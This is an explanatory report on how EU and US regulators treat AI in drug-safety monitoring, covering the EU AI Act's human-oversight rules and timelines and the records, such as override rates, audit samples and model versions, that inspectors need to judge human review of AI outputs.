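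In January 2026 the EMA and FDA published ten joint principles for good AI practice in drug development. The principles extend to safety monitoring, but they are broad and not binding. The most useful one for human review is that performance assessments should cover the complete system, including how people and AI work together. A vendor's test of the software alone would not meet this principle, but comparing the software alone, people alone and both together would come much closer.

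### What is new in 2026

Officials from both agencies said at a conference in June that international collaboration was influencing their AI policies, according to RAPS's *DIA*. The EMA plans further guidance that will include pharmacovigilance. The FDA's drug centre has added topics to its guidance plans for 2026, including the two in the title of RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. It is unclear whether the AI topic refers to the 2025 draft or to something new.

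Staff changes at the FDA make the US timetable harder to predict. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left. The acting commissioner says that AI remains a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft lists as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide AI work.

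The newest FDA text, a discussion paper from August summarised in Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), covers medical devices that use generative AI. Much like the drug guidance, it grades risk by how independently the device acts and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinician review of a sample of outputs. Comments are open until 19 October 2026. The paper does not apply to software that processes drug reports, and for rare errors a sample of outputs would have the same weakness as the sample of vials.

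### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main rules on human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

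These articles give people the means to intervene but set no minimum for how many errors overseers should catch. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection against it. The doctors who followed flawed advice from ChatGPT had all taken a course on using AI.

An AI system can count as high-risk in two main ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. It may also have a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, education or access to essential services. A program that codes or sorts case reports does not clearly fit either description, because medicines law is not among those product laws and pharmacovigilance is not a listed use.

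Some related tools may be high-risk. Software that tells a doctor whether a drug is harming a particular patient's eyes could be a medical device. The annex also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers, or assigns tasks based on their individual behaviour. A company that used AI to score its safety reviewers could therefore face stricter rules for that tool than for the tool whose output they check. CIOMS expects most organisations to need a case-by-case assessment, with legal advice where appropriate. Even if the company concludes that a tool is not high-risk, it should record its reasons and review them when it gives the tool a new task.

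The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, July 2026). For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The 2024 text also required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it, whatever the risk class. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening this duty, so companies should check the amended wording. These dates do not affect the 15-day deadline or the other duties under medicines law.

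### The records an inspector needs

CIOMS recommends documenting the risk assessment, the test plan and results, the plan for human oversight, the schedule for reviewing all of these, and a business continuity plan for when the AI fails. An inspector needs more detail than this to judge whether human review catches rare failures.

| Record | What it should contain | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could happen to patients after a miss, and who would notice | An estimate of staff hours saved |
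| Test results on rare cases | The number and source of the difficult cases, and every miss | One accuracy figure from the vendor |
| Routing rules | Each rule and cut-off, with dates, reasons and approvals | A policy that "high-risk cases receive human review" |
| Audit samples | How staff chose the reports, how many they read, and the upper limit on misses | "No errors found", with no sample size |
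| Overrides | The old value, the new value, the source line and the reason | A low override rate offered as proof of accuracy |
| Reviewer training and performance | The share of planted errors caught, by type of error | Certificates of attendance |
| Model versions | The model, prompt, settings and dictionary used for each report | The product's name and year of purchase |
| Corrective actions | The cause, the search for similar errors, and the test of the repair | A ticket marked "closed" |

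**Overrides** are easy to misread. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 codes and change 200 of them, an override rate of 0.2%. The software may have made 200 errors, all of which the reviewers caught. It may also have made 1,000, of which they caught one in five and left 800 in the database. The override rate is the same in both cases:

Override rate = error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

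The formula assumes that every change was a correction. To separate the two factors, the company needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. If they find 20 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate is that the software made 1,000 errors, with a plausible range of roughly 700 to 1,600. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers may also change codes that were right, so a high override rate doesn't prove careful review. A second person should therefore recheck samples of both the overrides and the outputs that reviewers left unchanged.

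**Test results** should include the individual misses as well as the totals, since an inspector who sees only "95% recall" cannot tell whether the other 5% were all handwritten letters. The company should also avoid implying that a program that finds 95% of the critical reports has found 95% of the harm, because most adverse drug reactions are never reported. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% went unreported.

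When somebody changes the **routing rules**, the record should show who approved the change, on what evidence and until when. For example, a manager might lower the confidence cut-off in a busy month, which sends fewer reports to human reviewers. CIOMS advises organisations to set the criteria for stricter or lighter checking as part of their oversight plan. Without criteria written in advance, an inspector cannot tell a planned reduction in human review from one that happened because staff fell behind.

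**Training records** should describe what reviewers learned about the particular system. CIOMS recommends training staff on the known situations in which its output needs human judgement, and evaluating whether the training meets their needs. At the centre that received the "Lamicil" e-mail, reviewers would learn that the program tends to replace an unknown drug name with the nearest one in the dictionary. To evaluate the training, the centre could give reviewers a set of similar reports without warning some weeks after the course.

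**Version records** have to include the model's output. Because a generative model's answers can vary, running the same report again does not prove what the reviewer saw. If a vendor hosts the model and updates it without notice, the company may not know which version the reviewer used.

Companies also have to keep the records for as long as investigators might need them. Where the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 26 requires users to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. EU medicines law requires companies to keep safety data on a product for at least ten years after its authorisation ends. A harm can take years to confirm, and if the company deleted its logs after six months, investigators can't use them to find out which early reports the program set aside and why.

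EU law requires a company to put a note of an audit's main findings in its pharmacovigilance system master file, and the company may remove the note only when it has fully carried out the **corrective actions**. For a software fault, this should mean finishing the whole look-back as well as repairing the program. Developers often close a ticket once the new code is running, when the old errors may still be in the database.

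An inspector can test all of these records by picking at random one report that the program set aside. The company should be able to produce the original message, the date it arrived, the program's output, the version and rule that applied, and the most recent audit of similar reports. If it can produce only the final database entry, nobody can tell whether it was reasonable to set the report aside or whether the program missed a serious case.
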